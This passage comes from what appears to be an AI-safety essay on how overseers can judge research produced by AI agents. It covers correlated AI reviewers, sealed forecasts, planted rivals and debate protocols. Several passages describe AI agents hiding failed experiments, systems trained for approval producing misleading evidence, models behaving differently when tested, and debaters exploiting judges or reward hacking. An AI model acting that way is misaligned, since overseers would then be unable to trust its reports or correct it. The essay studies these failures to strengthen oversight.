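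Oppenheim says that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had found the real problem with Weinberg's theory 35 years earlier, and that it involves entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one of two particles whose spins are always opposite, and O is the spin of Bob's particle. Before anyone measures, the average value of O is zero, so Weinberg's term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's is down and the average becomes −1. The term then takes effect immediately, however far away Bob is, and Gisin showed that such effects would allow signals faster than light. GPT-5's test misses this problem because it leaves out what Alice's measurement does to an entangled pair.

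Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, disputes Hsu's argument against Weinberg's term on different grounds. He shows that distant measurements remain independent in the sense the test requires, so the term passes. He later proved, in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026), that the same mathematical structure survives in a broad class of nonlinear theories. Diósi accepts that Weinberg's term can lead to signals faster than light, but denies that this makes the equation depend on how one slices spacetime. Oppenheim also rejects Hsu's argument, but thinks the signals do show a conflict with relativity.

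The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri is more favourable in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He calls the central idea neat and says he would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had proposed it. The test may still be useful for testing theories whose nonlocality is hard to see, such as one that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed in 2021. But Kajuri also points out that GPT-5 overlooked a 1994 result that casts doubt on the whole formalism. Hsu replied that this result concerns evolution over large stretches of spacetime, whereas his test needs only very small steps.

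The broader question is still open. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, have since proposed a nonlinear theory in which a measurement changes the quantum state only where light from the measurement can reach. They argue that the theory is compatible with relativity and does not allow faster-than-light signals.

The mistake was hard to see even for experts. Hsu and the journal's referees missed it, and Oppenheim did too at first. In his blog essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he originally criticised the paper for answering a question that physicists had settled decades before, and wrote that he had no reason to think it was wrong. Only when he looked more closely did he notice that the test measured the wrong thing, and he then corrected the essay. He also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none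 of them found the flaw until he pointed it out.

This supports part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Oppenheim disputed what the test showed, not how Hsu had calculated it, and a calculation is easier to check than its meaning. Three models from different companies missed the same flaw, so using several models was not enough to make their reviews independent. But the mistake does not seem peculiar to AI, since an experienced physicist and his referees made it too. Critics also examined the paper unusually closely because of how Hsu had produced it, so this case cannot show whether AI-assisted papers are wrong more often than others. The models Oppenheim tried were from late 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

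### Missing transcripts and unreported failures

Hsu did not say in his journal article that the main idea came from an AI. In the acknowledgements he wrote that he had used three models mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. In a separate article, he described GPT-5's larger role and included the exchanges that led to the idea. Oppenheim praises this openness, which also let others work out what had gone wrong.

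Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that most reports of AI discoveries leave out information needed to judge them. Without a transcript of everything people told the model, nobody can tell how much of the discovery was theirs. Nobody outside the company can search the training data to see whether the answer was already there, perhaps in another language. Companies keep changing their models, so even the original researchers may not be able to repeat their work. Researchers also often leave out failed attempts, and they rarely show what the same people could have achieved without AI. Mossel concludes that claims about these systems' reasoning ability do not meet Karl Popper's requirement that scientific claims be refutable. He wants the training method, data, model and full transcripts to be public.

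Mossel is right that the information he asks for affects how much a reported success should count, though companies are unlikely to publish all their training data. But "refutable" is the wrong word in some cases. If a company releases a model, anyone can give it new problems to test the claim that it can solve them.

OpenAI's mathematics release met some of his demands. The company disclosed roughly how many problems it had posed, which shows that the model made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues contrast this with the 45 per cent rate in an earlier announcement. But OpenAI had not released the model, and it published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

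For a proof that a computer has checked, these gaps affect only how much credit the model deserves. The theorem is just as true if the model failed on thousands of other problems. Experiments are different, because a success may be due to luck. Suppose a training method has no effect on honesty, but each experiment has a 5 per cent chance of making it look effective. An agent that runs twenty independent experiments then has a probability of

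1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

of getting at least one apparent success. If the agent reports only that experiment, the overseer will see what looks like good evidence for a method that does nothing.

Human scientists, like AI agents, can hide failed experiments. Nobody can record everything that happens in a laboratory, but a company that runs its own AI agents can record every experiment they start and every result they get. An overseer could use those records to count the experiments an agent left out of its paper, which she could rarely do for a human author.

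## Which criteria can an overseer of AI research still use?

A criterion helps an overseer only if true claims meet it more often than false ones. Suppose 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones come with an elegant explanation, so that elegance has a likelihood ratio of 3. If reviewers reward elegance, an AI system trained on their ratings will learn to supply it whether or not a claim is true. Once 85 per cent of its false claims are elegant too, the ratio falls to 90/85, or about 1.06, and elegance is almost no evidence of truth. This can happen even if the system does not intend to mislead anyone.

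A criterion that worked well in the history of science may therefore not work as well in AI research. Criteria are most reliable when an experiment or somebody else's choice, rather than anything the claimant controls, determines whether a claim meets them. Most of the criteria scientists have used have a version that satisfies this condition, but it is usually narrower than the original.

### Predictions sealed before the experiment

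A successful novel prediction was good evidence for a human theory when nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit the result, although Nicholson's false theory of the atom also made one. An AI system has more ways to produce a prediction that only looks novel. The result may have been in its training data, or the system may have made many predictions and reported only the ones that came true.

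*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines AI forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would reach completion. Every model could name most of the trials from their design alone, and the models recalled many of the outcomes. The trial registry also revealed some of the answers, because it records its enrolment figure after the outcome, even though the figure looks like part of a trial's plan. This figure alone accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent skill of a standard statistical forecast. The fairest test uses outcomes more recent than a model's training data. Such tests suggested that the models were not relying only on memory, but the samples were small.

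*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Before anyone knows the result, researchers should record the question, the information available to the system, its configuration and what people contributed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study planned before the models it tested existed. On 25 March 2026, the researchers registered their datasets, the 11 configurations they would use, their rules for excluding outputs and the criteria future models had to meet. They then ran the study on six new models, so they could not have tried out settings on those models until one gave the answer they wanted.

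A safety agent could do the same by giving the overseer numerical forecasts for a new model before another team trains it. The forecasts have to be risky, meaning that they would probably fail if the agent's explanation were wrong. Suppose a wrong explanation would leave the new model's score on an honesty test equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 100 per cent. A forecast of "above 80" would then succeed by luck two times in three, and a forecast of "between 94 and 96" one time in fifteen. If either forecast would succeed nine times in ten when the explanation is right, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.35 for the vague forecast and 13.5 for the precise one. Training that rewards successful forecasts will favour vague ones. The overseer should therefore ask what the main rival explanation predicts, and count only the forecasts on which the two explanations disagree.

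### Evidence that the claimant did not choose

Perrin's values of Avogadro's number were persuasive because they came from methods with different assumptions. Wegener's evidence from fossils, rocks and climates was weaker as a whole than it looked, because these lines of evidence shared some assumptions. An AI agent can make the evidence for a claim seem to agree by choosing what to report. Suppose a claim is false, but each line of evidence still has a one in five chance of supporting it. If an outsider picks five independent lines in advance, the chance that all five support the claim is 1 in 3,125. An agent that tries 25 such lines has a 58 per cent chance of finding at least five that support it, and can leave out the rest.

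Someone other than the agent making the claim should therefore choose the lines of evidence before the results are in, so that the agent can't select them for agreement. That person should look for lines that no single mistake would invalidate together. Two honesty tests on the same small model could both mislead if that model is unusual, and even tests on models from different developers may share a mistaken idea of what dishonesty looks like. Spotting such connections takes knowledge of the field, and the person choosing will sometimes miss one.

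Unexpected connections helped justify confidence in atoms, but Kelvin's mistaken theory that atoms are vortices also seemed to connect the permanence of matter with the colours of light that elements emit. A language model trained on much of the scientific literature can find a resemblance between almost any two problems, and can describe a connection as unexpected even when it searched for that connection.

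Asking another model whether the connection is new may not help. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the novelty of hypotheses from scientists' own papers and of AI-generated hypotheses for the same problems. On a scale from 1 to 9, one AI judge gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36. Another judge's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. The ratings that the researchers collected from scientists did not support this preference.

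A connection is stronger evidence if someone other than the agent picks the second problem. The overseer can give the agent's explanation, unchanged, to a separate team and ask them to apply it to a problem the agent had not seen. If the explanation yields a correct number there, the overseer should count it as a successful prediction. A satisfying story alone is at most a reason to investigate further.

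### Rival searches tested on planted rivals

Physicists were right to count the lack of a known rival as one reason to trust the Higgs mechanism. But earlier physicists argued for decades over whether light was a wave or a particle without conceiving of the theory that replaced both views. An agent trained to win approval for its own claim may also report that it found no rivals, or list only a few weak ones. Having another copy of the same model do the search removes this conflict of interest, but the copy has the same blind spots.

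Bao and colleagues found that language models tend to overlook null hypotheses, which claim that an effect is absent. They gave 26 models the puzzles behind scientists' papers, without the scientists' own hypotheses, and asked the models to propose some. The scientists had proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8 per cent of the papers, but every model did so far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, none of the models did.

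For a paper about a training method, the null hypothesis is that the method made no difference and the small models would have been honest anyway. An overseer should want to rule this out first. She can ask the searchers to consider it, which may be enough to correct this habit, but she cannot ask about rival explanations she has not thought of.

She can, however, measure how well a search for rival explanations works by testing it on problems whose correct explanation she knows and has never published. For example, her staff could secretly alter a set of small models. She gives a searcher the evidence along with a persuasive wrong explanation, and records whether it finds the correct one. If a model finds the correct one in 12 problems out of 20, its miss rate is about 40 per cent.

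She then tries another company's model, trained on different data. Suppose it also misses eight. If the two models failed independently, they would both miss only about three of the same problems (20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2). If they have seven misses in common, the second search adds very little to the first.

Somebody has already thought of every planted rival, so searchers probably miss real rivals more often than planted ones. The test is still useful for identifying poor searches. If a model finds none of the planted rivals, its failure to find a rival to the agent's claim is hardly evidence that none exists.

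### Fit with established knowledge, simplicity and fruitfulness

Geologists were right to reject Wegener's proposed forces for conflicting with established physics, but physicists who rejected light quanta for conflicting with the wave theory rejected a partly true idea. An AI system can describe almost any claim so that it sounds like accepted science, and its training may encourage this. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that an AI had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists judged hypotheses closer to their own ideas to be less novel but more probable, and they were more willing to pursue them. A system trained on such ratings would learn to tell experts what they already believe.

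Checking a claim against established knowledge is therefore more useful for finding problems than for reassurance. If the claim contradicts a well-tested result, the overseer has a specific question to ask, and the answer may show that the claim is wrong. She learns little from finding no contradiction, especially if the agent chose which results to compare the claim with.

Simplicity counted in favour of Copernicus's theory, but also in favour of the vortex theory of atoms, which turned out to be wrong. An AI agent's simple result may also be misleading because it came from a search through many alternatives. An agent might try forty formulas for how honesty changes with a model's size, then publish the one-line formula that fitted best. That formula has only two adjustable constants, but choosing it from forty was another way of fitting it to the data. Statistical scores that penalise extra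 constants don't account for this unless someone counts the discarded formulas. An overseer with complete records of the agent's work can count them, and can then test the chosen formula on data that wasn't used to choose it.

Fruitfulness was a good reason to work on a theory but a poor reason to believe it. Bohr took a valuable idea from Nicholson's atom, and Fresnel's ether led to correct predictions, though both theories were wrong. AI agents make fruitfulness a worse sign of truth, because they can write hundreds of follow-up papers that build on one another and never test the original claim. When they do, paper and citation counts are useless. Fruitfulness is still informative if other teams, with their own models, used the idea to get results that they could check. Even then, it should influence what an overseer funds rather than what she believes.

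### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The remaining criteria, the source's record and expert agreement, concern the people or systems behind a claim. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five sources of evidence:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
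2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the experts by other authorities, including formal credentials.
4. Evidence of the experts' interests and biases.
5. The experts' track records.

An overseer is in the same position if one AI system defends the training method and another attacks it. But if the two systems are copies of one model, several of these sources fail.

**Arguments.** A layperson usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but Goldman thought she might still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. He warned that quick, smooth answers can also come from debating skill. Training an AI for approval could produce that skill. If the debaters are copies of one model, both may miss the same objection, and then it will never come up. The three AI reviewers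 that missed the flaw in Hsu's physics paper came from different companies, and copies of one model would be even more likely to miss the same thing. A debate can still help if it leads the overseer to a disputed statement that she can check independently.

**Agreement from other experts.** This was an unreliable guide in the historical cases, since most physicists believed in the ether and most American geologists rejected drift. Goldman explains one reason with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two experts A and B who both accept a claim, the combined likelihood ratio is

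(how much likelier A is to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false) × (the same ratio for B, given that A has accepted it)

A follower accepts whatever the guru accepts, true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that the same holds if the follower agrees with the guru only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the follower does so equally often for true and false claims.

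Copies of a model come close to this. Running one several times may catch random slips, but it will not catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Different models are better, though not by as much as one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information with a standard formula:

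effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99 per cent of the time.

Newer models are more accurate but may share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right about 92 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges.

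Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90 to 91.5 per cent, less than the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok reached on their own. An overseer needs judges that are accurate and make different mistakes, and a less capable judge may meet only the second requirement. A judge with a different design may still make similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge and finds that their errors are correlated too.

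Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or she may have examined the first expert's reasons critically and been ready to reject them. An overseer can look for the same things in an AI reviewer. Its agreement should count if it ran its own experiments, or if, in earlier trials, it rejected false claims that the original agent accepted.

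Goldman treats **appraisals and credentials** as another form of agreement, because an authority certifies people who meet its own standards. They therefore fail in the same way as agreement when one copy of a model grades another. A benchmark score from an outside body is more informative, but it applies equally to every copy, so it cannot show which of two copies is right. It also covers only the abilities the benchmark tests.

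**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Two copies of a model share any bias from their training, so comparing them will not reveal it. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* that an AI system, unlike a scientist, does not risk a career or reputation by fabricating data. The company's interests still matter, so if it wants to release a model, the overseer should give more weight to a critic who gains nothing from the release.

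Goldman thought an expert's **track record** might be the layperson's best source of evidence. Laypeople can use it even when they can't judge the expert's present answers, he argues, because some claims become easy to check with time. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. Repeated successes of this kind show that someone has knowledge that others lack.

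A good record did not guarantee good judgement about a particular theory, as Kelvin's vortex atoms show. But a track record is the one source of evidence that works better for copies of a model than for people. A human expert may make only a few important predictions in a career, whereas an overseer can give a model thousands of questions, and the results apply to every copy. The results can show her how far to trust the copies, though they cannot help her choose between two of them.

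The overseer wants to use a record built on checkable claims to judge claims she cannot check. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. Studying how a system behaves where its work is easy to check is a way to judge the process, but it only works if the system behaves similarly elsewhere. A system trained for approval may have learned to be careful only where reviewers are likely to notice mistakes.

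Even without that problem, skill may not carry over. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on biological hypotheses from three fields. Each model saw the results of related experiments and estimated the probability that a hypothesis was right. Given one hypothesis that the data supported and one that they did not, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. Yet by the Brier score, their probabilities were no better than answering 50 per cent every time.

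Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model to give better probabilities. When they trained it on two of the fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost the knowledge needed to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Depending on the field, it kept 26 to 70 per cent of the performance of a model trained on all three.

*SciPredict* (2026) describes a related weakness in AI models, which could not tell which of their predictions to trust. Human experts, by contrast, predicted the results of experiments correctly about 80 per cent of the time when they thought the result was predictable, and about 5 per cent when they thought only the experiment could settle it.

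An overseer can still judge a system by its record, but only its record on claims that closely resemble the one in question. The system should state a probability for each claim and should not be able to tell which claims someone will later check. The overseer should keep a separate record for each kind of claim, because being right about whether a proof works shows little about whether a system can judge how well small models represent large ones.

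An overseer who uses Goldman's sources still needs expertise. She has to decide whether two reviewers reached their conclusions independently, or whether an old question resembles a new one, and she may get this wrong. Such questions are often easier to answer than whether the training method works.

### Why the criteria should not become a scoring rule

Hullman warns against turning these criteria into a checklist, having an AI system score each paper and accepting the ones with high scores. She examined 23 recent papers that connect signs an AI can detect with the quality of research, and found that they often fail to separate two tasks. The first is to check that a piece of work is what it claims to be, for example that its references exist and its code produces the reported numbers. AI systems are well suited to this. The second is to rank research by signs such as preregistration or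 robustness, which means that results stay similar when researchers vary the analysis. Hullman objects to the second because nobody has shown that such signs identify good science in general.

Her example of robustness shows a mistake a reviewer could make. Somebody chose which analyses to try, and those analyses may answer slightly different questions and may all share a faulty measurement. They are not a random sample, so a result that holds in 80 per cent of them does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of being true.

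How useful an indicator is also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Hullman used a statistical model based on psychology studies to estimate how much a reviewer gains from learning that a result was statistically significant or that it replicated. Both facts helped in judging whether the effect was large compared with the noise in the data, but not whether it was in the right direction.

*Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) describes how a measure designed for one purpose comes to be used for others. The journal impact factor was created to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People later used it to measure scientific impact in general, and then to judge individual articles and authors. Lee sees the same thing happening with an AI system that predicts whether psychology studies will replicate. Under the standard its creators used, 39 per cent of the studies in its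 training data had replicated. Under another common standard, which pools the original and new data, 68 per cent had. The second standard is better suited to deciding how much confidence a claim deserves, but the system's creators recommended their tool for that purpose too.

A scoring rule also changes the behaviour of the people it scores. Hullman notes that authors will put more effort into whatever the rule rewards and less into valuable work that is harder to measure, so she thinks any AI reviewer can be gamed. This shift could happen much faster with AI authors, because a developer can train a system directly on the score.

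Thais and colleagues want developers to build scientific AI systems that aim at traceable reasoning, coherence with existing knowledge, results that others can verify, accurate statements of uncertainty and explanations that people can understand. They also warn that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers can still train for these qualities to make research easier to check, as long as overseers do not take them as evidence that the research is right. Clear reasoning, for example, makes a paper easier to refute if it is wrong.

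Hullman does not want to ban AI from reviewing, but she asks anyone who proposes a check to say which decision it should inform, what has to be true for it to work and how it might fail. An overseer could add a rule that developers must not train an agent on the checks the overseer uses to judge its work, including the better versions of the criteria. An agent trained on planted rivals might become very good at finding them without getting any better at finding real ones.

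### Applying the criteria to the honesty claim

In the opening case, the agent's paper supports its claim with training results, honesty evaluations and probes, all from small models. The table shows what an overseer could ask for under each criterion. Researchers have tested some of these requests, at least in part. Those marked "inference" come from the historical cases and the logic of evidence, and have no record in AI safety research.

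| Criterion | What to ask for | Tested or inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Novel prediction | Sealed, precise forecasts for a somewhat larger model that another team will train | Partly tested: researchers have registered studies of models that did not yet exist. Use for safety claims is an inference |
| Concordance | Honesty tests that outsiders choose, on models from several developers | Inference |
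| Failed search for rivals | A search for other reasons why the small models looked honest, by models that have found planted rivals | Inference, though Bao and colleagues show that ordinary searches neglect null hypotheses |
| Unexpected connections | A correct forecast about some other behaviour that the agent did not study | Inference |
| Fit with established knowledge | An independent search for published results that conflict with the claim | Inference |
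| Simplicity | A count of every version of the method and of the tests that the agent tried | Statisticians have long penalised extra constants. Counting an agent's discarded attempts is an inference |
| Fruitfulness | Results that other teams obtained with the method, as a reason for more research only | Inference |
| Source's record | The agent's past forecasts of how results on small models would carry over to larger ones | Partly tested: Igoe and colleagues found that skill carried over poorly between fields |
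| Expert agreement | Reviewers who ran their own experiments or have caught errors that the agent missed | Partly tested: Hossain and colleagues and Kohli measured shared errors on simpler tasks |

The agent's record of forecasts about larger models is probably the most relevant of these. Every time the company trains a larger model, it can compare the model's behaviour with what the agent predicted from smaller ones. If the agent's forecasts have been accurate for several generations, the overseer has some direct evidence about the step that worries her. The evidence is limited because there have been few generations and because the next model may be the first that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

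Meeting the other requests would not close that gap. It can show that the small models really are honest and that the training method made them so, and it can make the result less likely to depend on one model or one kind of test.

### How the cost of error sets the threshold

Suppose the overseer at first thinks the method is as likely as not to keep the next model honest. The paper offers three lines of evidence, and she estimates that each would certainly appear if the claim is true and have a one in ten chance of appearing if it is false. If the lines were independent, they would multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10, to 1,000 to 1 in favour.

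But all three come from the same small models. The method might work perfectly on them and fail only at a larger scale, in which case all three results would appear although the claim is false. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 30 per cent chance that it is false in this way. The combined likelihood ratio is then

1 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001) = 3.3

and the odds are 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77 per cent. If stronger checks, including tests on somewhat larger models, reduced the 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the odds would be 19.6 to 1, or 95 per cent.

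Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on the decision. Compared with waiting, relying on the claim brings some gain if it is true and some loss if it is false. It is worth relying on when

odds that the claim is true > loss if it is false / gain if it is true

The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how the same evidence can justify one decision and not another:

| Decision | Loss ÷ gain | Odds needed | Paper alone (3.3 to 1) | After stronger checks (19.6 to 1) |
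|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another month of experiments on small models | 1/20 | 1 to 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Limited use of the new model under close monitoring | 10 | 10 to 1 | No | Yes |
| Full release | 500 | 500 to 1 | No | No |

The paper easily justifies pursuing the method, since even a 5 per cent chance that it works would warrant another month of experiments. It does not justify deployment. An overseer who treated the three lines of evidence as independent would have calculated odds of 1,000 to 1 and released the model. To justify odds of 500 to 1, she would have to reduce the chance that the method fails only at a larger scale from 30 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Experiments on smaller models alone seem unlikely to achieve that.

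The smaller loss from limited use, in the middle row, depends on a further safety claim, that the monitoring would catch a dishonest model before it did serious damage. The overseer needs separate evidence for this claim. If the same agent produced the evidence for both the monitoring and the training method, both might be wrong for the same reason.

Research alone cannot determine the ratios either. Thais and colleagues point out that whether to worry more about false positives or false negatives depends on people's values, interests and resources. A company that counts only its own losses will set a lower threshold than the public would, because other people would bear much of the harm from a dishonest model. Waiting can also do harm, for example if it delays a medical use of the model or leaves the market to a less careful competitor. Such harms increase the relative gain from release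 and lower the threshold, so an overseer should state them openly and not let them influence her estimate of whether the claim is true.

Hullman's method for valuing a sign also helps an overseer decide which evidence to collect next. It compares how well a decision-maker can expect to do with the evidence and without it, so evidence has value only if some possible result would change her decision. If no result on small models could raise the odds above 500 to 1, another batch of such results has no value for deciding whether to release. The same batch could be very valuable for the decision about limited use, where the odds have to rise only from 3.3 to 10.

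## How can these methods of oversight be organised and tested?

An overseer can ask for sealed forecasts and searches for planted rivals, but someone still has to judge the results. Debate and task decomposition are meant to turn that work into judgements people can make. To test whether these methods work, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

### How debate narrows a question

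Suppose an AI system has rewritten part of a large program, and the overseer cannot read all the code. Task decomposition could leave people and AI assistants with thousands of small questions to answer. Debate needs far fewer, because an opponent chooses which part to dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dispute. The second AI claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing the calculation step by step. The second then disputes only the step where the code calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check which version the program uses.

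If a calculation has 1,024 steps and each round halves the part in dispute, ten rounds leave a single step to check. But the judge's verdict on that step is a good guide to the whole argument only if the opponent would have found a mistake anywhere in it and the argument depends on its parts in a simple way.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, in three turns each of no more than 100 words. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and the judge could question it. About half the judges began with a false general belief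 about the topic. Everyone chose a statement before and after the exchange:

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote of a group of people, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement after debate is probably real, but debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The people who read debates happened to start about ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished only nine points higher. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, chance could easily produce a final gap of that size.

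The verdicts were also weak evidence. If a judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time whichever statement is true, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. When judges put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 3, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people in an experiment on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues studied 369 judges and found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

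### Weaker AI systems as judges

People cannot judge every debate that a company might use in training, so researchers also want to know whether a weaker AI can judge a stronger one. Encouragingly, AI judges in the COVID-19 experiment that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the decline could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so these results are only weak evidence of how well a model can judge claims beyond its own knowledge.

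Much of the earlier evidence for debate came from experiments in which the debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen. Some of the benefit came from the debaters finding the right passage, and the benefit shrank when the judge could read the text too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage by showing the judge the whole problem. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic raised a combined measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, and in the other two it made no difference.

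The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so most of the benefit came from one good critical review. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer could test both conditions on planted errors before relying on a critic.

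Training on debates is harder than judging them, because the AI can learn to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems that would convince a weaker model. Without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed

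(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 per cent of the gap.

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody could see accuracy falling and stop the training in time.

But the critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. That worked for mathematics, but a critic may need much more space to explain why a test on small models is misleading.

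### Arguments with a hidden flaw

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument whose mistake nobody can find. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that this happened in human debates that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a debater falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. A number that is not prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, and the square root of 8,633 is just under 93. So she splits her claim into three parts: there are no divisors from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 92. Her opponent soon finds that the last part is false, because 89 × 97 = 8,633.

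Now suppose the number has hundreds of digits and neither debater can find its divisors in a reasonable time. Both can still use a quick calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, to learn that the number is not prime. They then know that some part of the argument is false, but not which part. If there are many parts, the honest debater will probably challenge a true one and lose.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, divides her claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, no longer has to find the mistake; he estimates how probable each part is and how the parts might fail together. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. She earns points if his estimates are inconsistent between rounds in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, a person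 judges the remaining claim directly.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false part among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which part it is. Bob can reject the whole claim, say that exactly one part is false, and give each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, and if it is, Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she then divides that part into ten in the same way, his error falls to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from hiding the mistake.

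Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can keep any dishonest Alice's reward small without needing much more computing power than she has, as long as each claim has only a few parts. The bound on his work grows about eightfold with each extra part he considers at once, so going from three parts to ten multiplies it by several million. Three of the present authors found and corrected an error in how the first version of the theorem defined a stable argument.

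The price of this protection is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by casting a little doubt on every part. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that is stable, meaning that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

for some small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that a majority did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten deductions that must all be right, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is 64 debates in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical proofs to Lean and using debate for less exact claims.

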